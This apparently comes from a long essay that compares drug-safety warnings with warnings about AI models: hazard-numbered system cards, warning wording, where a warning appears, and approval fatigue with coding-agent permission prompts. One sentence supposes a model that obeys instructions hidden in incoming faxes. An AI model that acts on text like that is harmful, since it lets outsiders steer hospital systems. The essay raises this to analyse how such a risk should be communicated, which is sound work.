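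In *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a system card that links each revision to a numbered hazard. They borrow the idea from computer security, where each known flaw gets a public identifier. A hazard's number would combine a prefix, a year and a running count, as in ASH-2025-0142.

Their worked example is an imaginary health chatbot. Users discover they can get dangerous medical advice by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The safety team assigns the hazard a number, and engineers adjust a safety filter and the chatbot's standing instructions. The team then publishes version 1.3 of the card, with an entry that gives the date, the hazard number, a summary of the change and the parts of the system it affects. The entry for version 1.2, which made the chatbot faster, notes that no safety components changed,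 so readers can safely skip it, which they can't do with entries in most existing changelogs.

The card would also be machine-readable. A hospital's system could block the installation of any product whose card lists a hazard but not what the supplier has done about it. This would help with the Irish problem of letters in post trays, because the check would run even if nobody had read the card. A number could also be passed along a family of copied models more easily than a paragraph, since a maker can search for it and report whether the copy has the same fault.

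Sidhpurwala and colleagues concede that without a central registry, each developer would assign its own numbers, which could overlap or confuse people. The example entry also describes a fix more than it warns users. It contains no advice for people who acted on the chatbot's answers before version 1.3, and its link to the incident report is internal to the company.

### Choosing whom to tell and checking that they heard

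Unlike a drug company, a developer that sells access to a hosted model can use its own records to see which accounts requested the affected version and when, so it can write to only those accounts. This matters because some of the Irish doctors complained of getting too many irrelevant messages. The notice should give the exact version, the general names that pointed to it and the dates when they did.

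| Who can act | Route | Evidence of receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that build on the model | Email to a named safety contact at each affected account | Reply from the contact, with a call to those who do not answer |
| Hosts | Direct notice, with a request to forward it | Number of customers the host has told |
| Makers of copied models | Message through the sharing site, using the parent tags | Changed card on the copy |
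| Professionals using a finished product | Software company, employer or professional body | Short survey of a random sample |
| The public | Notice in the product | Short survey of a random sample |

Repeating the message through a second sender takes little effort, and the pegaptanib trial suggests that it may help. For a hospital, the second sender might be a professional association, since clinicians may treat an AI developer's email much as they treat a drug company's. The issuer should also ask each company to name the person who will pass the warning on. Otherwise, the pharmacist's software supplier and her hospital may each assume that the other has told her.

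Drug regulators are a poor model for checking whether warnings reach people. According to *Improving patient safety through medicine risk communication* (2026), there is still no standard, regular system for assessing whether drug safety messages work. Low survey response rates also make awareness hard to estimate. In the Dutch survey, about 1,004 of the 3,488 people asked said they were aware of the clopidogrel risk. Depending on how many nonrespondents also knew, true awareness could have been between 29% and 96%.

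An issuer would learn more by phoning fifty randomly chosen customers, and calling back until nearly all had answered, than by emailing 5,000 and hearing back from 300. It should ask them what goes wrong with scanned charts rather than whether they got the notice, because people can say they got it without having read it.

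## How to word the warning

A developer that discovers its model misreads doses on scanned charts could warn that the model "may make mistakes", or that nobody should use it to read doses from scans. Readers may respond quite differently to these two warnings. Drug regulators have tried many wordings, and researchers have measured what doctors did after some of them.

*Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* is a systematic review, a search for all the studies of a question that meet set criteria. Dusetzina and colleagues screened 1,432 articles from 1990 to 2010 and kept 49, covering 16 drugs or drug classes. A third of the 49 concerned antidepressants, so those studies have a large influence on the overall findings. They sorted the studies by what the FDA had asked doctors to do, and each kind of request has a rough equivalent in AI.

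| Request to doctors | Drug example | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor patients more | Test the liver during treatment with troglitazone | Check the output |
| Do not combine | Keep opioids and benzodiazepines apart | Do not connect the model to a given tool |
| Avoid in a subgroup | Do not give antipsychotics to people with dementia | Do not use the model for a given group or task |
| Take general care | Be aware of a new risk | The model may make mistakes |

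### Asking for more checks

Dusetzina found no evidence that the FDA's requests for extra tests had a large or lasting effect on monitoring, and repeating the advice added little. Doctors did tend to prescribe less of the drug. They may have remembered that it was dangerous but forgotten what the FDA wanted them to do about it, since Dusetzina also found that doctors and patients were largely unaware of the specific recommendations.

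Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, went on sale in the United States in March 1997 and left the market three years later, after reports of 90 cases of liver failure. While it was on sale, the FDA repeatedly told doctors to test patients' livers. Cluxton, Li and colleagues (2005) studied insurance claims from 7,226 troglitazone patients in Ohio's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes, in *Impact of regulatory labeling for troglitazone and rosiglitazone on hepatic enzyme monitoring*. Before the warnings, under 9% of patients had a liver test at the start of treatment. The share rose to 14% after two letters in late 1997 and later peaked at about 26%. It then dropped to 18% around June 1999, when a fourth letter went out and a newer drug of the same type came on sale.

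*More Evidence that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Regulatory Actions Fail* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2001) describes another study, in which testing at the start of treatment rose from 15% to 44.6%. Follow-up testing was much worse. The FDA raised the number of tests it required in the first year from none to six, then eight, then twelve. In the last period, 33.4% of patients had a test after one month of treatment and 13% after five months. Fewer than 5% had every required test.

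Arithmetic explains part of this. A doctor who remembers each of twelve tests 80% of the time will complete the full set for only about 7% of patients (0.8¹²). Following the warning "Check the output" takes far more repetition. If the pharmacist from the earlier example reads 60 charts in a shift and remembers each check 98% of the time, she will check every chart in only about 30% of her shifts (0.98⁶⁰). She will also find nothing wrong on most days, which makes the next check feel less necessary.

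A developer can narrow the warning to the outputs most likely to be wrong. If nearly all of a model's dosing errors involve decimal points, for example, the developer can ask users to check only doses that contain one. This works only if the developer has studied the errors closely enough to know where they occur.

### Warning against a combination

Dusetzina found that doctors responded gradually to warnings against prescribing two drugs together. In most examples, joint prescribing fell significantly only after more than a year or after repeated warnings.

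A stronger warning may change little in its first year, as happened with cisapride, a drug for night-time heartburn. Cisapride could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances in people who took certain other medicines or had certain illnesses. In June 1998 the FDA expanded the drug's boxed warning to rule out its use in these patients, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. *Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared the year before with the year after in two managed-care organisations and a state Medicaid programme. The share of cisapride users who should not have been taking it fell from 26% to 24% in one managed-care organisation, from 30% to 28% in the other and from 60% to 58% in the Medicaid programme. Results for new users were hardly better.

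The figures slightly understate the effect, because the number of people taking cisapride in the three databases also fell, from 24,840 to 22,459, or about 10%. If doctors respond to a warning by prescribing the drug less to all kinds of patients, the number at risk falls while the share at risk stays the same. Even so, most of the patients the FDA wanted off the drug seem to have stayed on it.

The FDA specified what ruled out prescribing cisapride, but the list was long and included some antibiotics, some antidepressants and several illnesses. A doctor had to remember the list and also know everything else the patient was taking.

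The FDA gave doctors a much shorter list in 2016, when it added a boxed warning about prescribing opioid painkillers together with benzodiazepines (sedatives). NEJM Journal Watch reports that joint prescriptions fell by 42% over four years, from about 5 million to 3 million a year. According to I.M. Matters (2022), the data come from a sample of pharmacies and other outlets that dispense nearly 92% of American retail prescriptions.

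The warning may not account for the whole 42% fall in combined prescriptions, because opioid prescriptions fell by 23% and benzodiazepine prescriptions by 14% over the same period. If doctors had cut back on each drug independently, the share of combined prescriptions remaining would be about 0.77 × 0.86 = 0.66, a fall of 34%. On this rough calculation, most of the decline could have happened without doctors paying special attention to the combination, although the warning may have contributed to the fall in each drug.

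Timing is another problem, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on prescribing opioids in March 2016, before the boxed warning. According to *Rates of Physician Coprescribing of Opioids and Benzodiazepines*, joint prescribing to long-term opioid users with commercial insurance rose by 0.52 percentage points a year before the guideline and fell by 0.95 points a year after it. Among patients in Medicare Advantage, private plans mainly for older people, it rose by 1.09 points a year before the guideline and fell by 1.06 points a year after it.

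*Opioid benzodiazepine coprescription slightly declines after boxed warning* (Healio, 2019) describes a study that tried to separate the warning's effect from the earlier trend. The researchers analyzed national prescriptions from January 2015 to December 2017 using an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of use after an event with what the earlier trend predicted. They found only a slight decline. This slight early effect and the large four-year fall are both consistent with Dusetzina's gradual pattern, but we can't tell from the four-year figure how much of the change the warning caused.

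The equivalent instruction for an AI model is about which systems it is connected to. For example, a developer that learns its model sometimes obeys text hidden in incoming faxes might tell software companies not to connect the model to a hospital's ordering system while it reads faxes. Such a warning could work faster than a drug warning, because a software company can remove a connection once for all its customers. The cisapride case suggests naming the few connections that matter most, since a long list of risky tools would leave each company to work out which ones it has.

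### Ruling out a group of patients

In a review, Dusetzina found that warnings against using a drug in a particular group of patients usually reduced its use in that group, but also among other people. *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a US government summary of the review, describes the declines as often large in the target group and modest among others.

Antipsychotics for people with dementia are the best case for studying wording, because the British medicines regulator warned about them twice. Doctors prescribe these drugs to calm agitation and other behavioural symptoms, but the benefit is small and the drugs raise the risk of stroke and death. In *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, Guthrie, Clark and colleagues (2013) followed people aged 65 and over with dementia at 87 Scottish general practices from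 2001 to 2011. They used a single interrupted time series to measure how prescribing changed after each warning.

| | March 2004 | March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Letter to all health professionals, marked urgent | Item in a bulletin with limited circulation |
| Drugs | Risperidone and olanzapine | All antipsychotics |
| New patients | Do not use for behavioural symptoms of dementia | Weigh risks and benefits carefully |
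| Existing patients | Review their treatment | No explicit request |
| Immediate change in share taking any antipsychotic | Down 5.9 percentage points | None |
| Trend per quarter | From +0.61 to +0.07 points | From +0.07 to −0.44 points |

A year after the 2004 letter, the share of patients taking an antipsychotic was about eight percentage points lower than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued (5.94 + 4 × 0.54). A year after the 2009 bulletin, the gap was about two points (4 × 0.51). The eight-point figure is probably too high, because it assumes that prescribing would have kept rising at the same rate.

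Doctors' responses closely matched the regulator's requests. In 2004 it asked them to review patients already on the drugs, and the share of patients coming off an antipsychotic jumped by about one percentage point in the next quarter. The share of people with dementia on risperidone, one of the two named drugs, fell from 12.5% to 5.6% in a single quarter. In 2009 the regulator urged care but did not ask for a review. Doctors gradually started fewer patients on antipsychotics but did not take more existing patients off them.

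Guthrie and colleagues think the 2004 letter worked better than the 2009 bulletin because it stated the risk clearly and told doctors which drugs to avoid, review and stop. But the regulator changed the delivery along with the wording, and an urgent letter to everybody would probably have worked better than a bulletin even with identical text. The risk described in 2009 was also already partly known. European and English authorities published reports on the problem at about the same time, so Guthrie and colleagues doubt that the bulletin caused even the slow decline.

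In Canada, three warnings between 2002 and 2005 slowed the growth of antipsychotic prescribing to people with dementia, but total prescribing to older people kept rising. In England, the government went beyond warnings and committed to cutting prescribing in dementia by two-thirds. The share of dementia patients on antipsychotics there fell from 17.0% in 2006 to 6.8% in 2011. In Scotland, which had no such target, it fell from 16.9% to 13.5%. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because English doctors recorded more than twice as many people with dementia by the end of the period. The target may still have reduced prescribing more than any wording of the warnings could.

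A warning about an AI model can tell people not to use it for a certain group or task, such as children's charts or doses on scanned charts. The warning is easier to follow if people can recognise the cases it covers. A pharmacist can find a dementia diagnosis in a patient's record and see that a chart is a scan, but she cannot see that a question is "complex" or that a case is "outside the training data", so she would have to guess when a warning in those terms applies.

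AI warnings could have the same spillover. If a developer tells hospitals not to use a model on scanned charts, some may also stop using it on typed ones, which it reads well. A warning can also reduce total use without helping the intended group. *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications When Considering Proximal Outcomes* (de Vries, Denig and colleagues, 2025) cites a hormonal drug whose overall prescribing dropped after a European warning, while the proportion going to the patients the warning was meant to protect did not improve.

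### Urging general caution

Dusetzina found that responses to general cautions varied widely and depended on context. The later antipsychotic warnings in Europe are an example. De Vries and colleagues class them as messages to "be aware" of a risk, and in the nine studies they collected on these warnings, 9 of 25 measures of prescribing changed significantly in the intended direction. None of the measures in the French and German studies did, while a British hospital study found a change on its only measure.

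Reviews since Dusetzina's disagree about whether specific instructions work better. In *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing*, Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020) reviewed 40 studies of 25 warnings. Where the data allowed, they used the same method to re-estimate how far prescribing had moved from its earlier trend after twelve months. Warnings that restricted or changed a drug's approved uses reduced prescribing by an average of 34%. "Be aware" messages, in which the regulator recommended no action, reduced it by 11%.

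The 95% confidence interval for restrictions runs from 12% to 55%, slightly overlapping the 8% to 15% interval for "be aware" messages. Delivery also matters. Restrictions that regulators sent by letter reduced prescribing by 42%, while those in bulletins reduced it by 17%, not much more than the average "be aware" message. Weatherburn and colleagues also rated most of the studies at high risk of bias, since medical journals or the news media had often reported the danger before the regulator acted.

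De Vries and colleagues reviewed 60 publications on 31 European warning letters and found, by contrast, that "be aware" messages were about as likely as restrictions to change prescribing. For 30 of the 103 outcomes, at least three-quarters of the analyses found a significant change in the intended direction.

The two results are compatible. De Vries and colleagues counted significant changes regardless of size, so falls of 11% and 34% could score the same, whereas Weatherburn and colleagues measured the size. Together, the reviews suggest that a general caution often has some effect but that a specific restriction tends to have a larger one.

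Neither wording is reliable. *Impact of safety-related regulatory action on drug use in ambulatory care* (Piening, Reber and colleagues, 2012) examined Dutch drug safety letters and found that use of the drug was lower in the short term in 28 of 58 cases, and that 20 letters led to long-term changes. A European review, *Impact of safety-related regulatory action on clinical practice* (Piening, Haaijer-Ruskamp and colleagues, 2012), found that well-designed interrupted time series gave a more mixed picture of the effects than simple before-and-after comparisons.

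### Several instructions in one letter

Comparing different warnings always mixes the effect of the wording with the effects of the drug, the danger and the delivery. Comparing several instructions in the same letter avoids much of this problem, because every doctor got them at the same time from the same sender. Some of the letters in the studies that de Vries and colleagues tabulated contain several instructions.

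| Drug and place | Change the dose | Restrict who gets it | Do not combine | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domperidone, five countries | 5 of 5 | 11 of 24 | 4 of 10 | – |
| Citalopram and escitalopram, Germany | 2 of 2 | – | 0 of 4 | – |
| Flupirtine, Germany | 1 of 1 | 0 of 4 | – | 0 of 1 |

Each cell gives the number of measures that changed significantly in the intended direction. The counts are small and come from only three letters, and the measures within a study overlap. Still, doctors followed the dose limit more consistently than the other advice in the same letter.

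A dose limit is probably easy to follow because it is a number. A doctor can apply it without knowing the patient's full history, and prescribing software can make it the default. Dusetzina's four kinds of request don't include dose limits as a separate category, but AI developers could also set numerical limits. A developer that finds its model loses track of long documents could tell customers to send no more than twenty pages at a time, instead of warning that "accuracy may decline with length". A software company could then build the limit into its product.

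### Rewriting a general caution

Suppose the assistant in the pharmacist's software carries this notice: "This assistant may make mistakes. Check important information." It applies equally to every version and every task. If the fault is in the March version of the model and the June version is free of it, the developer could send the software company this instead:

> The March version misreads some doses on scanned charts, usually by losing the decimal point, so that 2.5 mg becomes 25 mg. Do not use it to read doses from scans. Use the June version, which made no such errors in the same test, and request it by its exact name. For current patients, check every dose that the March version read from a scan against the original.

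This wording names the version, so the company can tell whether the warning applies, and the use, so it can keep using the model for typed charts. It also offers an alternative, which matters because Dusetzina found that doctors cut back on a drug more quickly when they had another one available. The check covers mistakes that may already be in patients' records, much as the 2004 letter prompted Scottish doctors to go back to their existing patients. The company and its hospitals can also finish this check, unlike a request to check everything from now on.

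The pharmacist cannot choose the model's version, so the same text would be useless to her. She needs something like: "This software may have misread doses on charts scanned before 12 June. For current patients, compare those doses with the scan. Until your hospital confirms the update, read scanned doses yourself." Both notices report the same finding, but each includes only steps its reader can take.

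Readers may assume that anything a specific warning leaves out is safe. In 2004 the British regulator warned of a stroke risk with two antipsychotics and added that it could not rule out the same risk with the others. Some doctors switched patients to other antipsychotics anyway, at first mainly haloperidol, and five years later the regulator warned that the risk applied to all of them. A developer that warns about scans should therefore say what it has not tested, such as "We have not tested photographs or faxes, so treat them as scans." If it does not yet know which uses are affected, a broad restriction for a short period is more honest than a precise one that turns out to be too narrow.

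We cannot tell from the drug studies how much the wording alone would matter for AI. Weatherburn and colleagues point out that regulators cannot randomly leave some doctors unwarned, but could compare an improved warning with the usual one. An AI company can easily do this by showing the general notice to half of its users and the specific one to the rest, and recording how often each group opens the original scan. If 20% of users open the scan with the general notice, detecting a rise to 30% would take about 290 users in each group (for 80% power at the 5% significance level). The company would need more users if it assigned whole hospitals to one notice or the other, which may be necessary because colleagues talk to each other.

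## Where to put the warning

The developer of the chart-reading model can put its warning in a reference document such as a system card, in a standing notice on the screen, or in an alert that appears when the pharmacist is about to accept a dose. The reference document has room for every detail, but she has never opened it. The standing notice is always in view, which makes it easy to ignore. The alert reaches her when it matters, but it interrupts her, and after enough interruptions she may stop reading the alerts.

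### From the system card to the screen

In June 2026, Anthropic took only days to move a disclosure from the system card to the screen. It concerned limits on how well Claude Fable 5 would help people build the most advanced AI models. According to the original passage, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), a weaker model would visibly take over when a request touched on cybersecurity or biology. For requests about advanced AI development, Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective, for instance by modifying the user's prompt.

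Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the disclosure took up one paragraph of a 319-page card. Ready, who trains small models for his own travel app, complained that after a bad answer he could not tell whether the model was confused or a hidden restriction had applied. Reading the card would not have helped him, because it described the policy but could not show which answers the policy had affected.

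Critics found the paragraph within hours of the release. Anthropic apologised the next day and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026). According to the revised system card, Anthropic's apps now show users which model handled a flagged request. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason in a fixed category. A software company can write code that responds to that reason, for example by sending the request to another model.

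In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so it would have to be robust, which takes time. The company could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false positives. This is a fair argument for keeping some information off the screen, but it doesn't apply to warnings about misread doses, since the pharmacist doesn't want to get around them.

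The system card had an effect because outsiders read it and made a fuss. A paragraph about scanned charts would probably get less attention.

### Standing notices and what they change

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle wrong answers from AI. It distinguishes skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A notice can change one of these without changing the others. General warnings that errors are possible are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial, Kıyak and colleagues showed some medical students the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice, which made no detectable difference to how far they followed the chatbot's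 diagnostic advice.

A much larger experiment measured opinions of the chatbot separately from its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat each person's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner that stayed above the conversation throughout:

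- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A warning that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong.
- The same warning, with a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Both explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals and competence, and made people less likely to say they would use it again. The largest of these effects was 0.18 standard deviations, so about 57% of people who saw no label trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw the warning did. Neither warning significantly changed how strongly people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

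The evidence that warnings reduce trust in the chatbot more than its influence is stronger for willingness to make amends than for people's belief that they were in the right. Each explicit warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by a statistically significant 0.11 standard deviations. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, which was not significant. These estimates are too close to show that the warnings changed one opinion but not the other. The estimated effects on willingness to make amends were +0.06 and −0.01, and the confidence interval for the strongest warning excludes an improvement of 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance was worth detecting.

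Lower reliance on AI is not always an improvement. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), who gave 400 people AI advice on logic questions from a law-school admission test and on estimating quantities from images. They tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of words where the model's uncertainty was high, and answers that left users to work out the conclusion. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after poor decisions about when to rely on the AI.

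Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user working alone would get half of them right. If she accepts every answer, she scores 80. If a disclaimer makes her reject 20 answers at random and work those questions out herself, she scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 74. If a warning helps her pick out the 20 wrong answers, she scores 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 90. With either the disclaimer or the warning, she relies on the model less, and a survey might show the same drop in trust.

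The position of a notice on the screen might also matter, but the evidence is thin. In an exploratory study, *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice on finance, medicine and AI. Each passage had either no disclaimer or one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at an average of 3.23 for small type, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner. The differences were not significant.

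The group with no disclaimer gave an average of 3.12. People can't be influenced by a disclaimer they never saw, so the question probably measured something else, such as general caution. The study is therefore weak evidence that placement doesn't matter. The written comments are more interesting, because some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One said it made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information. A general notice about possible errors may therefore make people trust a particular answer more.

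### Marking the doubtful parts

A developer can also mark the parts of an answer that the model is unsure about. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 4,927 American adults read AI-generated search results on nine topics, such as gun control and how often adults need vaccines. Some saw low-confidence passages highlighted in orange, and some also saw high-confidence passages in green.

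Highlighting lowered trust and willingness to share the answer, even when it included green passages. People also clicked less and spent less time on the results, which suggests they weren't using the colours to decide what to check. Li and Aral did not measure whether people ended up with correct beliefs, so we can't tell whether the lower trust helped them.

References had the opposite effect. People trusted answers more when they came with links, and broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. Links had a better effect in another experiment. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), each participant answered eight questions with help from an AI that, unknown to them, was right half the time. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people relied less on its wrong answers when it cited sources. Explanations without sources made them rely more on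 both right and wrong answers.

The two experiments are compatible. Li and Aral asked people how credible an answer seemed, mostly on contested political topics, whereas the other experiment asked questions with a correct answer, which a source could help people find. A link probably helps when it makes checking easier and the reader has a reason to check.

Stated confidence affects readers too. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people in which seeing a model's answers along with its confidence appeared to raise participants' own confidence substantially. That makes a model's overconfidence harder for users to correct. Blanchard and colleagues report two results that are more promising. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the model's stated confidence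 matched its real accuracy. Cabrera and colleagues found that people caught more errors after reading a description of where an AI system tends to fail, which fits the drug evidence in favour of specific warnings.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some laws require standing or repeated notices on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 covers both adults and minors. It requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the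 interaction continues.

The plain banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested is close to what these laws require, and it had no detectable effect. But participants already knew they were testing a chatbot, so the banner may have told them nothing new. The laws may matter more for someone who has been misled into thinking a chatbot is a person, a situation this experiment could not test.

A reminder could also distress some users. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night because they have nobody else probably knows that it is software. Reminding them adds no information and may make them feel more alone, perhaps during a crisis. In the sycophancy experiment, no label significantly reduced people's feeling that the chatbot understood, validated and cared for them. This is slightly reassuring, but those participants had talked to the chatbot for only eight turns, and the researchers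 did not report a measure of distress. An operator could test reminders at the start and in the middle of conversations, and compare what people write in the minutes afterwards.

The three-hour interval also fits poorly with how people may use these products. A teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would never see a repeated reminder. One who talks for nine hours on a Saturday would see only a few, so they are unlikely to become as tiresome as a prompt that appears every minute.

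### Alerts at the moment of decision

Medicine has far more experience with alerts that appear during a decision. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software can check the order against the patient's record and warn of a problem. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of these alerts. Prescribing improved in 8 of the 13 randomised trials (62%) and in 50 of the 56 before-and-after or time-series studies (89%). If study design made no difference, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

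The weaker designs probably make alerts look more effective than they are. A hospital is likely to install an alert when it has become worried about a type of error, and it may retrain its staff at the same time. Errors that have just peaked also tend to fall on their own. In a before-and-after study, all of these changes can look like effects of the alert, whereas in a randomised trial they affect both groups. Of the 56 weaker studies, only 12 accounted for seasonal changes, and only 29 clearly compared similar groups of patients or clinicians. Journals may also be less likely to publish a disappointing before-and-after study than a disappointing trial.

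The trials have flaws too. Only seven of the 13 reported calculating how many participants they needed, so some of the five that found no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. Alerts probably do often improve prescribing, but less reliably than the 89% suggests. AI developers could easily overestimate an alert's effect too, because they may add it in the same release as a better model.

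The results also vary with what the alert is about. For 43 of the studies, Bell and colleagues could link the results to a particular type of alert. These are the main types:

| Alert | Improved prescribing, all designs | Improved prescribing, randomised trials |
|---|---|---|
| Dose outside the normal range | 6 of 7 | 0 of 1 |
| Problem with a laboratory result | 9 of 11 | 2 of 3 |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 8 of 9 | 1 of 1 |
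| Two drugs that interact | 5 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's condition | 4 of 8 | 0 of 2 |

The warning letters showed a similar pattern, with doctors following dose limits more consistently than advice about combinations. An alert about a dose usually comes with an obvious correction, while an alert about two interacting drugs may leave the doctor to decide which one the patient can do without. The randomised trials don't confirm the pattern, but there are too few of them to contradict it.

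Most of the alerts were interruptive, meaning the clinician had to respond before continuing. Four studies tested only passive alerts, which appear on the screen but need no response, and all four found better prescribing. None of the four was a randomised trial, so drug research offers no strong evidence for passive alerts, the kind that most resembles an AI disclaimer.

Interruptions can also do harm. In one trial, an alert that almost blocked orders for warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, and the researchers ended the trial early. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients, and seven of those 11 found a benefit. One of the better results came from a randomised trial of alerts tailored to intensive care, in which doctors gave fewer high-risk drug combinations and patients had shorter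 stays.

### What happens when the alerts repeat

An older review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which Bell and colleagues cite, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them can be the right decision. If 10 of every 100 alerts matter, a doctor with a 90% override rate may have acted on all ten of those or on none of them.

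The danger is habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequences. Reading an alert takes a few seconds and usually reveals nothing, so skipping it usually does no harm. After enough harmless alerts, doctors click "continue" out of habit, even when the alert is important.

Coding agents, which write and run code on a user's computer, provide the clearest AI evidence of this. Many ask for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe.

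Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would notice a dangerous command. The testers did not know that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

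The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, although tiredness could also explain part of it. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than a programmer on a real project, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check. In the same test, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. But the requests were a poor safeguard even early in a session, before any long run of harmless requests, when the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

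About 62% of users had already clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used a setting that skips the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue". The company does not report how many people switched off the requests out of fatigue and how many because they had decided the risk was small.

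Users pay more attention to some requests than others. They reject 39% of an agent's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual commands. Part of the difference may be that people reject a plan because they want something else, not because it is dangerous. But plans come up less often, and they concern things users have opinions on.

The form of a prompt can matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts designed to make people think before accepting an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Participants who saw the "WhatIf" prompt missed errors most often, and those who saw the "Assumptions" prompt missed them least often. Only the difference between these two groups was significant. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends adding friction, such as an extra click, which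 can slow people down, but the click may become automatic.

### Placing the warning about scanned charts

If the pharmacist's software asked her to confirm the dose on every chart, she would get 60 requests in a shift. Suppose the model makes nearly all its mistakes on scanned charts where the dose has a decimal point, and five of the 60 charts are like this. Alerts on only those five would interrupt her a twelfth as often, and each would be much more likely to flag a mistake.

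The alert should show the relevant strip of the scan beside the dose the model read, so she can compare "2.5 mg" with "25 mg" at a glance. If the warning sends her to another screen to find the chart, she will probably skip it when there is a queue at the counter. This check is unusually easy to provide because the chart-reading software already has the image, whereas a doctor's prescribing alert works with structured data.

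The alert should not block the dose unless the pharmacist has another way to proceed, given what happened to the four patients whose antibiotic arrived late. It should also ask more than "Are you sure?", because she can answer that without looking at the scan. A question that has her choose between the two readings of the dose would be harder to answer by habit, but the software company should test it before relying on it.

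The developer cannot build this alert, because the software company controls the screen. But the developer's API could mark each dose that came from a scan, much as it can return a reason when Fable 5 refuses a request. The software company could turn that mark into an alert, and the system card could explain what the mark means and how the developer tested for the fault. If the software company can't add an alert, a permanent notice is still worth putting on the chart-reading screen, where it can describe the fault, but not on every screen in the product.

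## Measuring whether use changed

Suppose the software company adds its alert, and a month later the pharmacist and her colleagues accept fewer doses from scanned charts. The alert may have caused the drop, but the hospital may also have scanned fewer charts that month, or staff may have been growing wary of the software for half a year. To distinguish between these explanations, the company needs an estimate of what staff would have done without the alert.

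Drug researchers have two main ways to estimate what use would have been without a warning. An interrupted time series projects it from the earlier trend, and a difference-in-differences analysis uses the change in a group that the warning did not affect. An AI provider can also choose at random who gets the warning first, which drug regulators almost never do.

### The boxed warning on montelukast

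Montelukast treats asthma and hay fever. The FDA approved it in 1998, issued alerts about possible psychiatric side effects in 2008 and 2009, and announced a boxed warning in March 2020. The agency advised doctors to decide case by case whether to prescribe the drug for asthma, and to prescribe it for hay fever only when other treatments had not helped.

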